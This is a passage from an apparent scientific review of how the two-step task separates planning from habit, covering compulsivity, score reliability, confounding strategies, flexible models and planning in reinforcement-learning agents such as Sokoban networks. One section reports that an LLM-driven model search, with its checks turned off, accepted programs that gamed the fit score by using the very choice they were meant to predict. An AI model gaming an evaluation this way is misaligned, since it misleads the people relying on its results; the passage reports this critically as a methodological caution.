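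In *Cognitive arbitration between candidate dimensions of psychopathology*, Fox, Teckentrup and colleagues (2025) tested whether another way of grouping symptoms would predict planning better than the compulsivity grouping from 2016. They generated 7,665 candidate groupings from different combinations of questionnaires and compared them in five datasets with 4,990 people in total. The 2016 compulsivity grouping ranked ninth, and the top one was only slightly better. One of the five datasets was the 2016 sample from which the groupings came, but the effect was statistically significant in every dataset.

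The effect is consistent but very small. Differences in compulsivity accounted for about 1% of the variation in planning scores, so the task can't identify who has a compulsive disorder. The evidence is also correlational. Weak planning might lead to compulsions, compulsive thoughts might distract people from planning, or some other trait might affect both. *Neural mechanisms underlying cognitive inflexibility in obsessive-compulsive disorder*, a 2026 review, argues that weak model-based control may allow habits more influence, in which case the two explanations of compulsion could both be correct.

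The strength of the relationship between planning and compulsivity also depends on the version of the task. In *Using smartphones to optimise and scale-up the assessment of model-based planning*, Donegan, Brown and colleagues (2023) analyzed data from 5,005 players of a game they built, in which people chose between two containers of colored balls and then shot at diamonds. The relationship was stronger when the common transition had a probability of 70% than when it was 80%. Adding trials hardly strengthened it, because the early trials were the most informative. Compulsive people may therefore have more difficulty working out a new task than using a familiar model.

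### How reliable the scores are

A score that changes each time someone takes the test can't correlate strongly with a lasting trait. Shahar, Hauser and colleagues (2019), in *Improving the reliability of model-based decision-making estimates*, examined 554 people aged 14 to 24 who did the task twice, typically about a year and a half apart. Interaction scores from the two sessions had a correlation of 0.28, which rose to 0.40 when the researchers used the whole group's results to stabilize each person's estimate. For w in the standard hybrid model, the correlations were only 0.16 and 0.21.

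Much of this change is noise, though some may be real, since young people develop over a year and a half. The interaction score combines four stay probabilities, each with its own error, and two of them rely on the small number of trials with rare transitions. Shahar and colleagues estimated that a reliable score would take about 350 trials. Of the 31 studies they found that used the task in this way, 25 had 201 trials or fewer.

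Shahar and colleagues got better results by also using reaction times. Planners tend to choose the first symbol that commonly leads to the best second-stage symbol, so after a common transition they often find one option clearly better than the other and choose quickly. After a rare transition, the options are more often close in value, and planners take longer to choose. When the researchers combined this slowing with the interaction score into one underlying measure, its correlation across the two sessions was 0.75. In simulations with 200 trials, adding reaction times raised the correlation between the true and estimated w from 0.61 to 0.90.

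Other estimates vary widely. Donegan and colleagues cite one analysis in which test-retest correlations ranged from −0.10 to 0.91, with a median of 0.45, depending on how the researchers calculated the scores. *Model-Based Planning Deficits in Compulsivity Are Linked to Faulty Neural Representations* (2021) reports a correlation of 0.71 between two halves of a single session, though consistency is easier to achieve within a session than over months.

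Unreliable scores are a particular problem for small clinical studies. Shahar and colleagues simulated two groups that differed in w by half a standard deviation, a medium-sized effect. With 100 people per group and 200 trials each, an experiment would detect the difference only 11% of the time, even when the analysis included reaction times. With 500 people per group, the figure rose to 53%. If a small study finds no difference between patients and healthy people, that is therefore only weak evidence that none exists.

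### Planning to a limited depth

The two-step task is also too short to show how far ahead someone can plan. *Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions* (2025) compares people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area behind the forehead, with people who had brain damage elsewhere or none. In a board game that required four pieces in a row, those with ventromedial damage looked fewer moves ahead than the others. On a version of the two-step task, the groups did not differ, and none of them, including the healthy group, showed evidence of planning.

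Planning need not be all or nothing. A chess player may think three moves ahead and then judge the resulting position by experience. Keramati, Smittenaar and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning defines a habitual-goal–directed spectrum*, call this strategy "plan-until-habit". The person simulates k steps, adds up the expected rewards, and uses a cached value for everything after that:

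Q(s,a) = r₀ + γ · r₁ + … + γᵏ⁻¹ · rₖ₋₁ + γᵏ · Q_cached(s′,a′)

Here s′ and a′ are the state and action where the simulation stops. The person relies entirely on cached values when k is zero and plans fully when k is large enough to reach the end of the task.

To distinguish these depths, Keramati and colleagues added another stage to the task. The first choice led to one of two second-stage states, and a choice there led to one of four final states. Both transitions were common 70% of the time and rare 30% of the time. Only one final state held a reward at any moment, and after about five trials the reward moved. After a rewarded trial, each depth of planning predicts a different pattern for the next first choice:

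| Transitions on the rewarded trial | Cached values only | One step of planning | Two steps of planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common, then common | stay | stay | stay |
| Common, then rare | stay | stay | switch |
| Rare, then common | stay | switch | switch |
| Rare, then rare | stay | switch | stay |

Someone who plans one step tries to return to the second-stage state that came before the reward, so only the first transition matters. Someone who plans two steps aims for the final state. A rare second transition leads to a final state that is easier to reach from the other second-stage state, so after two rare transitions, the best way to get back to the final state is to repeat the first choice.

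Fifteen people had two seconds for each choice, and another fifteen had 0.7 seconds. Each did about 400 trials. In both groups, a mixture of one-step and two-step planning best described the first-stage choices, and there was no need to add a learner that used only cached values. The group with 0.7 seconds relied more on one-step planning. People who relied more on one-step planning at the first stage also tended to rely more on cached values at the second stage, where only one step remained.

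The groups were small, and one result did not fit the prediction, since one-step planning after unrewarded trials was no stronger under time pressure. Still, simple reinforcement doesn't easily explain switching after a rare first transition and a common second one, and one-step planning doesn't easily explain staying after two rare transitions. The original two-step task can't separate these strategies. It leaves nothing to plan beyond the next screen, so a person who looks one step ahead and then uses learned values for the symbols there counts as a full planner.

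## Other strategies that produce the same two-step choices

Researchers usually take the interaction between reward and transition in the two-step task as evidence of planning, and the main effect of reward as evidence of cached values. Either inference can be wrong, because a learner that never predicts where its first choice will lead can produce the interaction, and a person who plans with a mistaken model of the task can produce the main effect. Researchers are more likely to mistake another strategy for planning in animals, which train for thousands of trials on simplified versions of the task. They are more likely to mistake planning for the use of cached values in people, who do only about 200 trials and rely on the experimenter's instructions to understand the rules.

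### An artifact in the stay probabilities

*Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015) simulates several kinds of learner on the original task and on a reduced version better suited to animals. In the reduced version, 80% of transitions are common and each second screen offers only one option. One second screen gives a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%, and these probabilities swap every 50 trials. These changes make planning worthwhile, as the simulated planner earned a reward on 65% of trials, compared with 59% for a learner that directly reinforces its first choice.

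On the reduced task, the reinforcement learner's choices showed a clear interaction between reward and transition, even though the learner ignores transitions and so should show none. The learner's existing preferences at the start of each trial caused the interaction.

Suppose A usually leads to screen X, as before, and X is currently the better screen, so A is the correct choice. The learner chooses correctly on 70% of trials. A correct choice leads to a common transition and a reward 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time, while an incorrect choice does so only 0.8 × 0.2 = 16% of the time. Sorting trials by what happened therefore also sorts them by whether the choice was correct:

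| What happened | Chance after a correct choice | Chance after an incorrect choice | Share of such trials that began with a correct choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common transition, reward | 64% | 16% | 90% |
| Rare transition, reward | 4% | 16% | 37% |
| Common transition, no reward | 16% | 64% | 37% |
| Rare transition, no reward | 16% | 4% | 90% |

When the learner chooses correctly, it usually has a strong preference for that option already, whereas before an incorrect choice the two values are usually close, or it picks the less valued option at random. One trial changes the values only partly, so the learner is more likely to repeat a choice it strongly preferred beforehand. It therefore stays more often after the trials in the first and last rows, as a planner would, even though a reward has the same effect on its values after either transition.

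Akam and colleagues tested a correction that other researchers had proposed, which adds a term to the regression for whether the last choice was correct. The interaction disappeared for the reinforcement learner but only shrank by about a third for the planner. When the chances of reward drifted instead of swapping, the term also had to reflect how much better the correct option was. The new term overlaps with the interaction, so separating them reliably may take more data.

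The artifact hardly affects the original task, where transitions and rewards are so random that a learner's preferences barely predict what will happen next. In 100,000 simulated trials, the reinforcement learner's interaction was detectable but tiny, and Akam and colleagues did not think it cast doubt on the published human results. The artifact matters more when experimenters redesign the task. Feher da Silva and Hare (2018), in *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results*, also found that fairly small design changes can make a purely model-free learner produce the interaction.

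### Using the last reward as a cue

The correction does not help with a learner whose choices actually depend on the transition. Akam and colleagues described one that treats the end of each trial as a cue for the next. It keeps separate cached values for A and B in each of four situations, defined by which screen it last reached and whether it got a reward there.

These values differ because a reward at X is a sign that X is currently the better screen. If the two screens were equally likely to be better beforehand, a reward at X raises the chance for X to 80%. Choosing A pays off 68% of the time when X is better and 32% of the time when Y is better. After a reward at X, A therefore pays off 0.8 × 68% + 0.2 × 32% = 61% of the time, and B only 39%, ignoring the occasional swap. The learner never does this calculation. Its cached values approach these averages through ordinary trial and error,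 and it ends up with four fixed rules:

| Last trial ended with | Next choice |
|---|---|
| Reward at X | A |
| Reward at Y | B |
| No reward at X | B |
| No reward at Y | A |

If the learner chooses A and gets a reward after a common transition, the reward came at X, so it chooses A again. If it gets a reward after a rare transition, the reward came at Y, so it switches to B. Without a reward, it switches after a common transition and stays with A after a rare one. A planner shows the same pattern, but this learner has no transition model and does not predict where A or B will lead.

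On the reduced task, this strategy earned more than ordinary model-free learning. An animal that has learned the rules also has nothing further to update when the screens swap. Experimenters can detect the strategy by checking whether earlier trials affect the next choice, since under this strategy only the most recent trial does. A planner's values combine many trials, so the influence of each one fades gradually.

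### Inferring which screen is better

A more sophisticated learner keeps track of how likely it is that X is the better screen. If p is that probability before a reward at X, the probability afterwards is:

p′ = 0.8p / (0.8p + 0.2(1 − p))

The learner's probability that X is better starts at 0.5. One reward at X raises it to 0.8, and a second raises it to 0.94. A reward at Y then lowers it back to 0.8. After each trial, the learner also moves the probability slightly towards 0.5, in case the screens have swapped. It then follows a fixed rule of choosing A most of the time when X is probably better and B most of the time when Y is. Akam and colleagues assumed the learner had already acquired this rule and did not simulate how it did so.

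In hidden-state inference, the learner infers a fact about the task that it can't observe directly, such as which second-step state is currently more likely to be rewarded. If A usually leads to X, a reward at X favors A on the next trial, however the learner reached X. The learner therefore stays with A if it chose A, but switches to A if it reached X through a rare transition from B. This produces the same interaction between reward and transition type as model-based planning. Because the learner carries its probability estimate from trial to trial, the effect of each reward fades gradually, as it does for a planner. The two strategies also earn about the same amount of reward.

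Akam and colleagues tried to tell the strategies apart by fitting every model to each simulated learner's choices. The model that had generated the choices always fitted best, including on the original task. But the differences between the planner and the hidden-state learner were small, even though each simulated learner had done 100,000 trials, far more than real experiments provide. Real subjects may also combine strategies, and none of the models is likely to describe any subject exactly.

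Akam and colleagues considered these shortcuts unlikely in most human studies, because people hear about the transitions beforehand and have little chance in 200 trials to discover how the location of a reward predicts the best next choice. The shortcuts are more plausible after extended practice. In the study by Economides and colleagues, practiced people seemed to keep planning despite a digit task, but they may have been using inference and a fixed rule instead.

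Experimenters can make the shortcuts harder to use by occasionally reversing the transitions, so that A starts to lead mainly to Y. A rule such as "after a reward at X, choose A" then fails, while a planner only has to update its transition model. Hidden-state inference could still work, but the learner would have to track both the transitions and the rewards and need a rule for each combination.

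### Hidden-state inference in mice

Mice can learn to make this kind of inference. In *Inference-Based Decisions in a Hidden State Foraging Task*, 18 mice moved between two ports, only one of which could give water at any moment. A single drop was enough to show that a port was active, so earlier drops added no information about whether it still was. In the first three days, mice that had received more drops at a port tolerated more failures before leaving, as they would if each drop raised the port's cached value. By days 10 to 12, the number of drops had less effect on how many failures they tolerated.

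In *Dopamine-independent effect of rewards on choices through hidden-state inference*, Blanco-Pozo, Akam and Walton (2024) looked for the same ability in a two-step task. They trained 18 mice to choose a left or right port, which led to an upper or lower port that might give water. The task resembled the reduced version, with added periods when the upper and lower ports each gave water half the time. Over 181,323 trials, the mice's choices showed a strong interaction between reward and transition.

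The transition affected the mice's next choice after a reward but hardly at all after no reward, and neither a standard planner nor a standard hidden-state learner matched this pattern. Blanco-Pozo and colleagues adjusted both models to respond differently to reward and no reward, and both then reproduced the pattern closely. Neither comparing the models' fits nor fitting a mixture of them showed which model described the mice better, even with about 10,000 trials per mouse, some 50 times as many as a typical human participant supplies.

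The researchers therefore examined recordings of dopamine activity, which resembles reward prediction errors. In the standard planner, the values of the two final ports are independent, but in hidden-state inference, a reward at one port also lowers the expected value of the other. The recordings matched hidden-state inference, because a mouse's dopamine response on reaching one final port was weaker if it had been rewarded at the other on the previous trial.

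This result is good evidence that the mice understood how the two ports were related, but weaker evidence about how they made the first choice. A mouse could infer which final port was better and then use either a fixed rule or a transition model to choose how to get there. Both would produce the same dopamine response at the final port.

Blanco-Pozo and colleagues also used light to activate dopamine neurons in seven other mice. Activating them just after the first choice made the mice more likely to repeat it. Activating them when the outcome appeared did not affect the next choice, and suppressing them in another group had no effect either. Rewards thus seem to have influenced the next choice because the mice used them as evidence of which port was better, not because a dopamine signal strengthened the preceding action.

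The researchers reproduced most of these findings in an artificial network with two parts. One part learned to predict the next observation, and in doing so came to track which port was better. The other learned by trial and error which action led to reward, given the first part's activity. The network therefore contained a predictive model, but it used the predictions only to train the first part. Its choices still showed the interaction, even though it never used the predictions to compare possible actions.

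### Planning with a mistaken model

The opposite error can also occur. *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?*, a blog post about a 2020 article by Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare, reports that the researchers set out to study habits and found that rewards sometimes made people less likely to repeat a choice, in a way that neither planning nor cached values could explain. They concluded that participants had misunderstood the task. When they rewrote the instructions as a story, the evidence of model-free learning disappeared.

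In the poster *Model-free or muddled models in the two-stage task?*, Feher da Silva and Hare (2018) simulated planners with wrong beliefs about the task. One believed that choosing a particular first symbol halved the value of the symbols on the second screen. Another used a learning rate of 0.8 for outcomes after common transitions but 0.2 after rare ones, as a person might if they saw rare transitions as accidents not worth learning from. The standard analyses classified both planners as mixtures of model-based and model-free control.

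The worked example from the two-step task shows how unequal learning rates have this effect. As before, each screen has one symbol worth 0.5, which the person picks, and one worth 0.25, and β is 5:

| Last trial, after choosing A | Planned values of A and B | Chance of staying |
|---|---|---|
| Common transition, reward | 0.78, 0.62 | 69% |
| Rare transition, reward | 0.53, 0.57 | 45% |
| Common transition, no reward | 0.325, 0.425 | 38% |
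| Rare transition, no reward | 0.47, 0.43 | 55% |

Averaged over the two transitions, this person stays after 57% of rewarded trials and 46% of unrewarded ones. A planner with equal learning rates would stay after 50% of each. The 11-point difference is a main effect of reward. Researchers would normally attribute it to cached values, but this person has no cached values for the first choice. Akam and colleagues found a similar problem with planners that constantly revise their estimates of the transitions. When these planners relied too heavily on the latest transition, the main effect of reward became larger than the interaction.

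Feher da Silva and Hare then tested 45 people on tasks with the same probabilities as the original. The instructions told a story about either magic carpets or spaceships and gave a reason for the rare transitions. The poster compares the results with those of two earlier studies:

| Study | People | Median w |
|---|---|---|
| Daw and colleagues | 17 | 0.39 |
| Kool and colleagues, original task | 206 | 0.27 |
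| Magic carpet story | 21 or 24 | 0.76 |
| Spaceship story | 21 or 24 | 0.79 |

The interaction was also about six times as large as in the study by Kool and colleagues. A median w of 0.76 or 0.79 may understate how much people planned, because w can't exceed 1, so errors in estimating it can only lower a pure planner's score.

A small effect of reward remained in the spaceship task, but it did not behave like a cached value. People saw several first-stage displays that looked different but meant the same thing. A value cached for one display should not affect choices on another, yet the effect of reward was about as large when the display changed. A mistaken belief about the task would affect choices across displays.

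These results are strong evidence that ordinary instructions leave many people confused, and that the hybrid model misclassifies some of this confusion as model-free control. They are weaker evidence that people have no model-free control at all. The story groups were small, and they were compared with participants in other studies, who may have differed in more than their instructions. A later replication used the magic carpet story with 59 people and again found a mixture of strategies, even after excluding the few who had misunderstood the rules.

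*Automatic value learning results in counterproductive human behavior* (Ben-Artzi, Pereg and colleagues, 2026) also reports signs of cached values in people who understood their task. Participants repeatedly chose between two colors for a chance of a reward. The colors changed sides at random, and everyone had to pass a quiz on the rules, including that the side didn't matter. When two new colors appeared, people were still about four percentage points more likely to choose the same side if it had just been rewarded. This happened whether the instructions were abstract or told a story, and in another experiment it persisted through three days of practice.

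Ben-Artzi and colleagues found the same tendency when they reanalyzed two-step data from 50 people to whom Feher da Silva and colleagues had explained the task with a story. A mistaken model of the task is a poor explanation for an effect that persists despite clear instructions, a quiz and three days of experience. But people attached the value to a side of the screen, not to the first-stage symbol, so the finding does not show that cached values produced the main effect of reward in other studies.

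The standard analysis can also describe planning too narrowly. Gijsen, Grundei and Blankenburg (2022), in *Active inference and the two-step task*, reanalyzed four datasets, including both of the story experiments, with a planning model that assigns value to information as well as reward, so it sometimes chooses an option because that option's current reward probability is uncertain. This model fitted better than the hybrid in the two datasets with the most evidence of planning, and about as well in the other two. Roughly half of the participants seemed sensitive to information, although the model did not fully reproduce how they explored.

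Mistaken models of the task could also explain some of the low planning scores of people with compulsive symptoms. Giving participants clearer instructions and asking them about the rules would help researchers check this.

### Choosing a sequence of actions in advance

Amir Dezfouli and Bernard Balleine proposed another way for a planner to look model-free. People often combine actions into a sequence and carry it out without reconsidering each step, as when tying their shoelaces. In the two-step task, a person could decide at the start to choose A and then press left, whichever screen appears.

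If this person passes through Y on a rare transition and wins, they learn that "A, then left" led to money. Because they ignored the screen in between, they don't credit B for usually leading to Y. On the next trial, they are more likely to repeat the sequence, including A. This produces a main effect of reward regardless of the transition. The person is still planning, because they choose the sequence for the outcome they expect it to produce.

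Morris and Cushman (2019) noticed in *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* that this explanation depends on the task having only two outcomes. A person can then think of every trial as ending in one of two states, money or no money, and learn how often each sequence leads to money. They replaced these outcomes with scores from −5 to 5. Representing each score as a separate end state would require 11 states and 44 changing probabilities. A person could much more simply treat each second-stage choice as leading to its own end state and learn what that state is currently worth.

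Suppose a participant chooses A, makes a rare transition to Y, presses left and gets a high score. With this simpler representation, the score raises the value of the state reached by pressing left at Y. The sequence that most often leads there is "B, then left", so a planner who uses sequences should now favor B. In their simulations, planning with sequences no longer produced a main effect of reward, while model-free learning still did.

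In two experiments, people continued to show the model-free pattern but also showed evidence of choosing sequences, so Morris and Cushman concluded that people use both model-free control and action sequences. Their results count against the claim that action sequences explain all apparently model-free choices. The results don't exclude planning with a mistaken model, which could produce a main effect of reward with graded scores as well. A participant might also have simplified the scores into good and bad, in which case action sequences could still explain the choices.

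### Fitting more flexible models

Each of these disputes concerns a strategy that the hybrid model leaves out. Some researchers have tried to avoid this problem by fitting models that make fewer assumptions about how people and animals choose. In *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025) trained small networks to predict each subject's next choice. A recurrent network's activity carries over from one trial to the next, so it can summarize past choices and rewards. The networks for animals needed only one to four units, and they were not designed to cache values, plan or infer a hidden state.

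The networks predicted animals' choices better than over 30 conventional models, including versions of all three strategies. They also did better on data from 1,961 people on the original two-step task, though the best networks for people had 5 to 20 units. Even a network with one or two units has 40 to 80 adjustable weights, compared with 2 to 10 parameters in a conventional model, so the researchers scored every model on trials it had not been fitted to.

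When Ji-An and colleagues generated artificial choices from known reinforcement-learning and inference models, the networks predicted the choices as well as the models that generated them. Because the networks can reproduce either strategy, their better predictions do not by themselves identify which one a subject uses. To learn more, the researchers had to examine how each trained network's preferences changed from trial to trial.

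This revealed a pattern that the conventional models had missed. After a rare transition and a reward, cached values favor repeating the choice and planning favors switching. In several rats and mice, the fitted networks instead moved toward having no preference. Animals that showed more of this indifference also tended to perform better (correlation 0.62). The finding describes the animals' behavior more exactly, and any account of their strategy now has to explain it, but it does not identify the process in the animal that produces the indifference.

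The method also needs a lot of data. The networks began to outperform conventional models only after 500 to 3,000 trials per subject. Ji-An and colleagues reduced this to about 350 trials for one typical mouse by training a large network on all the animals, then training a small one to copy its predictions for that mouse.

*Centaur* (2024) describes a much larger model of the same general kind, a language model trained on more than ten million choices by 60,092 people in 160 experiments. It predicted people's choices in the magic carpet task better than a hybrid model did, although its training had included only the spaceship version. But in later tests, it still generally outperformed conventional models after researchers removed crucial task information from its input. It was probably using regularities in the choices themselves, which can improve predictions without showing how people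 use the rules.

A third approach is to search automatically for equations that a researcher can read. Kwon, Seo and Lee (2026), in *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models*, used a language model to write and repeatedly revise candidate models as short programs. They tested it on the 548 people from the first sample of Gillan and colleagues. The score they used rewards accurate prediction and penalizes extra parameters, and lower is better:

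| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Model-free learner | 258 |
| Hybrid model | 255 |
| Search starting from a minimal model | 241 |
| Search starting from the model-free learner | 221 |
| Search starting from the hybrid model | 221 |

The discovered models clearly predicted people's choices better than the hybrid did. However, searches that began with a planning component ended with the same average score as searches that began without one, so the score is no reason to prefer either starting point.

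Kwon and colleagues also showed that a model can score better without describing the mind more accurately. Their system normally rejects programs that break basic rules, for instance by using the choice they are supposed to predict. When they turned off this check and a second one that removes redundant parameters, searches that started from the model-free learner averaged 158, far better than any model in the table (lower is better). Up to 18% of the programs these searches accepted gave different answers when run twice on the same data, and a few used the person's actual choice. No person could have chosen in that way.

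Kwon and colleagues compared each model's parameters with other measurements to judge whether the model describes something real about people. In the models that passed their checks, the weight on planning was consistently higher in people with higher IQs and lower in older people, as earlier studies had found. The correlations were small, about 0.12 to 0.19 for IQ and −0.19 to −0.23 for age. They suggest that the weight measures a real difference between people, but that difference could just as easily be in how well people understood the instructions as in how much they planned.

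## Reinforcement-learning agents tested for model-based behavior

Researchers who study rats and people must infer how a choice was made largely from the choices themselves. Those who study artificial agents also know an agent's training and components, and can read or change its internal activity, so they can check what a behavioral test detects. Some agents behave like planners although they have no built-in model, while others have one and still fail a test that closely resembles the two-feeder maze.

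### A network with memory on the two-step task

Meta-reinforcement learning trains a network with memory on many related tasks until it can learn new ones through its activity while its weights stay fixed. *Learning to Reinforcement Learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2016) applied this method to a simplified two-step task. Each of two first-stage actions led to its usual second state 75% of the time and to the other state 25% of the time. One of the second states gave a reward on 90% of visits and the other on 10%. The transition probabilities never changed, but the better second state varied at random between episodes of ten trials.

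The training algorithm was model-free. It adjusted the network's weights so that actions that had brought more reward than expected became more likely. An adjustment that always favored one action would help in half the episodes and hurt in the other half, so to do better than chance, the network had to use what had happened earlier in the same episode. It could do this because it received its last action and last reward as inputs, and because its activity carried over from one trial to the next. Over many episodes, training favored weights that used this information to choose the next action well.

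Wang and colleagues then fixed the network's weights and measured stay probabilities in new episodes. The network tended to repeat its choice after a rewarded common transition and to switch after a rewarded rare one, a profile they call perfectly model-based. When they withheld the reward input, the network performed at chance. It was therefore learning within each episode through its activity alone. The training algorithm had produced this method of learning but did not use it.

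That method need not be planning, because Akam and colleagues found that a model-free learner can make the same choices if it uses the last trial's outcome as a cue. Wang and colleagues cite this finding and suspect that their network works this way. The transitions in their task never change, so the network's weights could store the fixed rules that this shortcut requires.

In another of their experiments, the network learned a strategy other than repeating rewarded choices. It chose among eleven options in episodes of five trials. Nine options gave a reward of 1 and one gave 5. The eleventh gave between 0.1 and 1, and the amount identified the option that gave 5. On the first trial, this informative option averaged 0.55, while a guess among the others averaged 1.4. The trained network still chose the informative option first, then chose the option that gave 5 on every remaining trial. It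 needed only to learn a fixed response to each of the ten possible amounts, though the same behavior in a person would look like planning.

### A flexible policy and a simple one

Occasionally reversing the transitions makes such fixed rules harder to use. *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control* (Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues, 2023) used a two-step task in which the transitions had a 5% chance of reversing on each trial. A cue showed which transitions currently applied, but the agent had to learn what the cue meant. The better and worse second states also had a 2.5% chance of swapping on each trial.

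Their agent consists of two recurrent networks that have the same size and receive the same inputs. A flexible network chooses every action. A simple network learns to copy the flexible network's choices, but noise in its weights limits how complicated its behavior can become. In simplified form, training maximizes:

reward − λ · (complexity of the simple policy + difference between the two policies)

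The weight λ sets how much the two penalties matter. The flexible network can depart from the simple one, but this is worthwhile only if it brings enough extra reward.

With some settings, the flexible network's choices showed the interaction between reward and transition that planning predicts, while the simple network's showed a main effect of reward. When Moskovitz and colleagues removed the flexible network, the agent's behavior became less model-based. They argue that a rule that uses the cue is more complicated than one that ignores it, so the limit on complexity pushes the simple network toward model-free choices.

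The theory does not firmly predict this clean division. Moskovitz and colleagues tried 54 combinations of settings, and most produced a mixture of the two patterns. They count this in the theory's favor, since people usually show a mixture too, but a theory that fits both results is harder to test. The simple network gives another reason not to treat a main effect of reward as proof of cached values. It responds to the last reward, which it receives as an input, but it learns by copying another network's choices, not from the reward.

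The same agent can form something like a habit. In one simulation, it chose between pressing a lever, which had a 50% chance of earning a reward of 1, and leisure, which always earned 0.1. After 100 to 2,000 trials, pressing stopped earning rewards and leisure gained a 50% chance of earning an extra 1. Psychologists call this omission, because the agent earns the reward by not pressing. In another version, pressing stopped earning rewards but leisure still earned only 0.1. Moskovitz and colleagues call this contingency degradation, although it is closer to extinction, since no free rewards replace the ones that pressing used to earn.

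The longer the agent trained before the change, the more it kept pressing afterward. Early in training, the simple network does not strongly favor any action, so the flexible network can stop pressing with little penalty. After long training, the simple network has copied the pressing, and any other choice incurs a penalty. Removing the simple network weakened the effect, much as damage to the dorsolateral striatum does in rats. The mechanism resembles the account in which habits strengthen through repetition, except that the simple network copies the flexible network's probabilities of choosing each action, not just the actions it took.

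Moskovitz and colleagues measured the agent's pressing after it had experienced the new arrangement for 750 trials, so the result concerns how slowly a habit fades. Neither simulation is an outcome devaluation test, which would measure what the agent does before it can relearn.

A navigation task gives clearer evidence that the two networks have different functions. In a grid of four rooms, a cue indicated which of two goals the agent should reach, and one goal was correct in 90% of training episodes. The intact agent could reach either goal. Without the flexible network, it ignored the cue and always went to the more common goal.

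### Extra thinking time in Sokoban

The two-step task requires a planner to look only one step ahead. In Sokoban, an agent must push four boxes onto four targets. It cannot pull a box, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Guez and colleagues trained networks without a built-in model on up to 900,000 of these puzzles. Their networks have layers of memory cells arranged like the squares of the puzzle, and can update each layer several times before every move.

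After a billion training steps, one of these networks solved 99% of puzzles it had not seen before, while an earlier agent with a built-in model solved 84%. When Guez and colleagues raised the number of boxes from four to seven, their network's success rate fell by only 3.5%. It also needed relatively few examples. After training on 10,000 puzzles, it did 6.5% worse on new puzzles than on the ones it had practiced, while a smaller network did 33.5% worse.

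These results show that the network had not simply memorized solutions, but they are weaker evidence of planning. A large network with no memory from one move to the next solved 96% of new puzzles, so most of these puzzles may not require an agent to keep a plan between moves. The best network also solved fewer of the hardest puzzles than a tree-search program guided by a small network did. It solved 80% in under 48 minutes of testing, while the search program solved 94% in ten hours.

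Guez and colleagues found a more specific sign of planning by giving the networks extra time, which should not help an agent that only looks up a stored response. They forced each network to start a puzzle with up to ten actions that had no effect, so the puzzle stayed the same while the network could keep updating its memory. This improved performance on medium-difficulty puzzles by about 5%, whereas a simpler memory network did not improve.

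Extra thinking time helps most where foresight matters. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), it helped more on puzzles with longer solutions. On some puzzles, the agent without extra time pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early, and six thinking steps prevented the mistake. However, the benefit did not depend on how many positions a standard search program had to examine, so if the network was searching, it was searching differently from that program.

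A network could also benefit from extra time without predicting the consequences of its moves, for example because information about distant parts of the puzzle spreads slowly through its layers.

### Plans inside the Sokoban network

Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence what it does. To look for plans, they trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the network's activity at each square of the puzzle. One probe predicted whether the agent would later push a box off that square, and in which direction. Another predicted whether the agent would step onto the square, and from which side.

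A probe can sometimes succeed by computing the answer itself. Bush and colleagues made this unlikely by giving each probe only 160 adjustable weights. They also trained similar probes on the visible puzzle instead of the network's activity, and these did far worse. The network's activity therefore contained information about future moves that a simple probe could not get from the puzzle alone.

The decoded directions usually formed paths from boxes to targets. The network extended several of these paths at once, working forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. In one puzzle, it first planned a short route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. Two findings link these plans to the behavioral sign of planning, the agent's benefit from extra thinking time. The plans emerged during training at about the same time as this benefit. *Planning in a recurrent neural network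 that plays Sokoban* also reports that they became more accurate when the network had more time.

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined how another network of this type builds its plans. The network's memory has 96 channels, each holding one number for every square. They found that 59 of these channels store planned paths. For instance, high activity at a square in one channel means that a box on that square will go right.

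To test this reading, Taufeeque and colleagues erased what the channels had stored from earlier steps but let them respond to the current view of the puzzle. Erasing the 59 path channels lowered the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still lowered it by 41.3%, so the larger number of path channels does not fully explain the difference. In a separate test, they changed the activity in the channels for planned moves and pushes, and the agent took a different action in 88% of attempts.

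The network's weights also contain part of a transition model. Some weights extend a path by one square in the direction of a push, to where the box would go. Where a path meets an obstacle, negative activity spreads back along it and removes its last few steps, so that another path can replace it. The network had trained only on 10-by-10 grids, but Taufeeque and colleagues enabled it to solve a 40-by-40 puzzle by making the path-extending weights 1.4 times as strong. They found similar channels and weights in four other separately trained networks.

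This is much stronger evidence of planning than a high success rate or a benefit from extra time. However, the agent's knowledge of where moves lead is limited to how it and the boxes move on a grid, and Taufeeque and colleagues could not work out what 21 of the network's 96 channels do.

### A reward change at one of two exits

Looking inside an agent is slow work, and each kind of agent needs its own method. van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020), in *The LoCA Regret*, instead designed a behavioral test that works for almost any reinforcement-learning agent. LoCA stands for local change adaptation. The test is a form of outcome devaluation, with two exits, T1 and T2, in place of the two feeders:

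| Phase | Reward at T1 | Reward at T2 | Where training runs start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | anywhere |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | only close to T1 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | anywhere |

A one-way boundary surrounds T1. In the second phase, the agent starts inside it and can leave only through T1, so it discovers the lower reward without seeing any other part of the environment. This is like putting the rat directly into the left room, where it finds the feeder empty.

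For an agent ten steps from each exit, with a discount factor of 0.97, the route to T1 is worth 3.04 in the first phase and the route to T2 is worth 1.52. The change at T1 lowers the value of the T1 route to 0.76, so the agent should go to T2 instead. As in the two-feeder maze, a planner switches at once and a cached-value learner does not.

In the original version, van Seijen and colleagues paused training at intervals during the third phase and started the agent about halfway between the exits. They recorded f, the fraction of runs that reached T2 within a time limit, and calculated:

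regret = Σ (1 − f) · training steps between tests

An agent that goes to T2 from the very first test has a regret of zero. In a small grid, they compared this score with the regret of the same learners when they had to learn the new rewards from scratch:

| Learner | Regret from scratch | Regret after phases 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | 7,290 | 0 |
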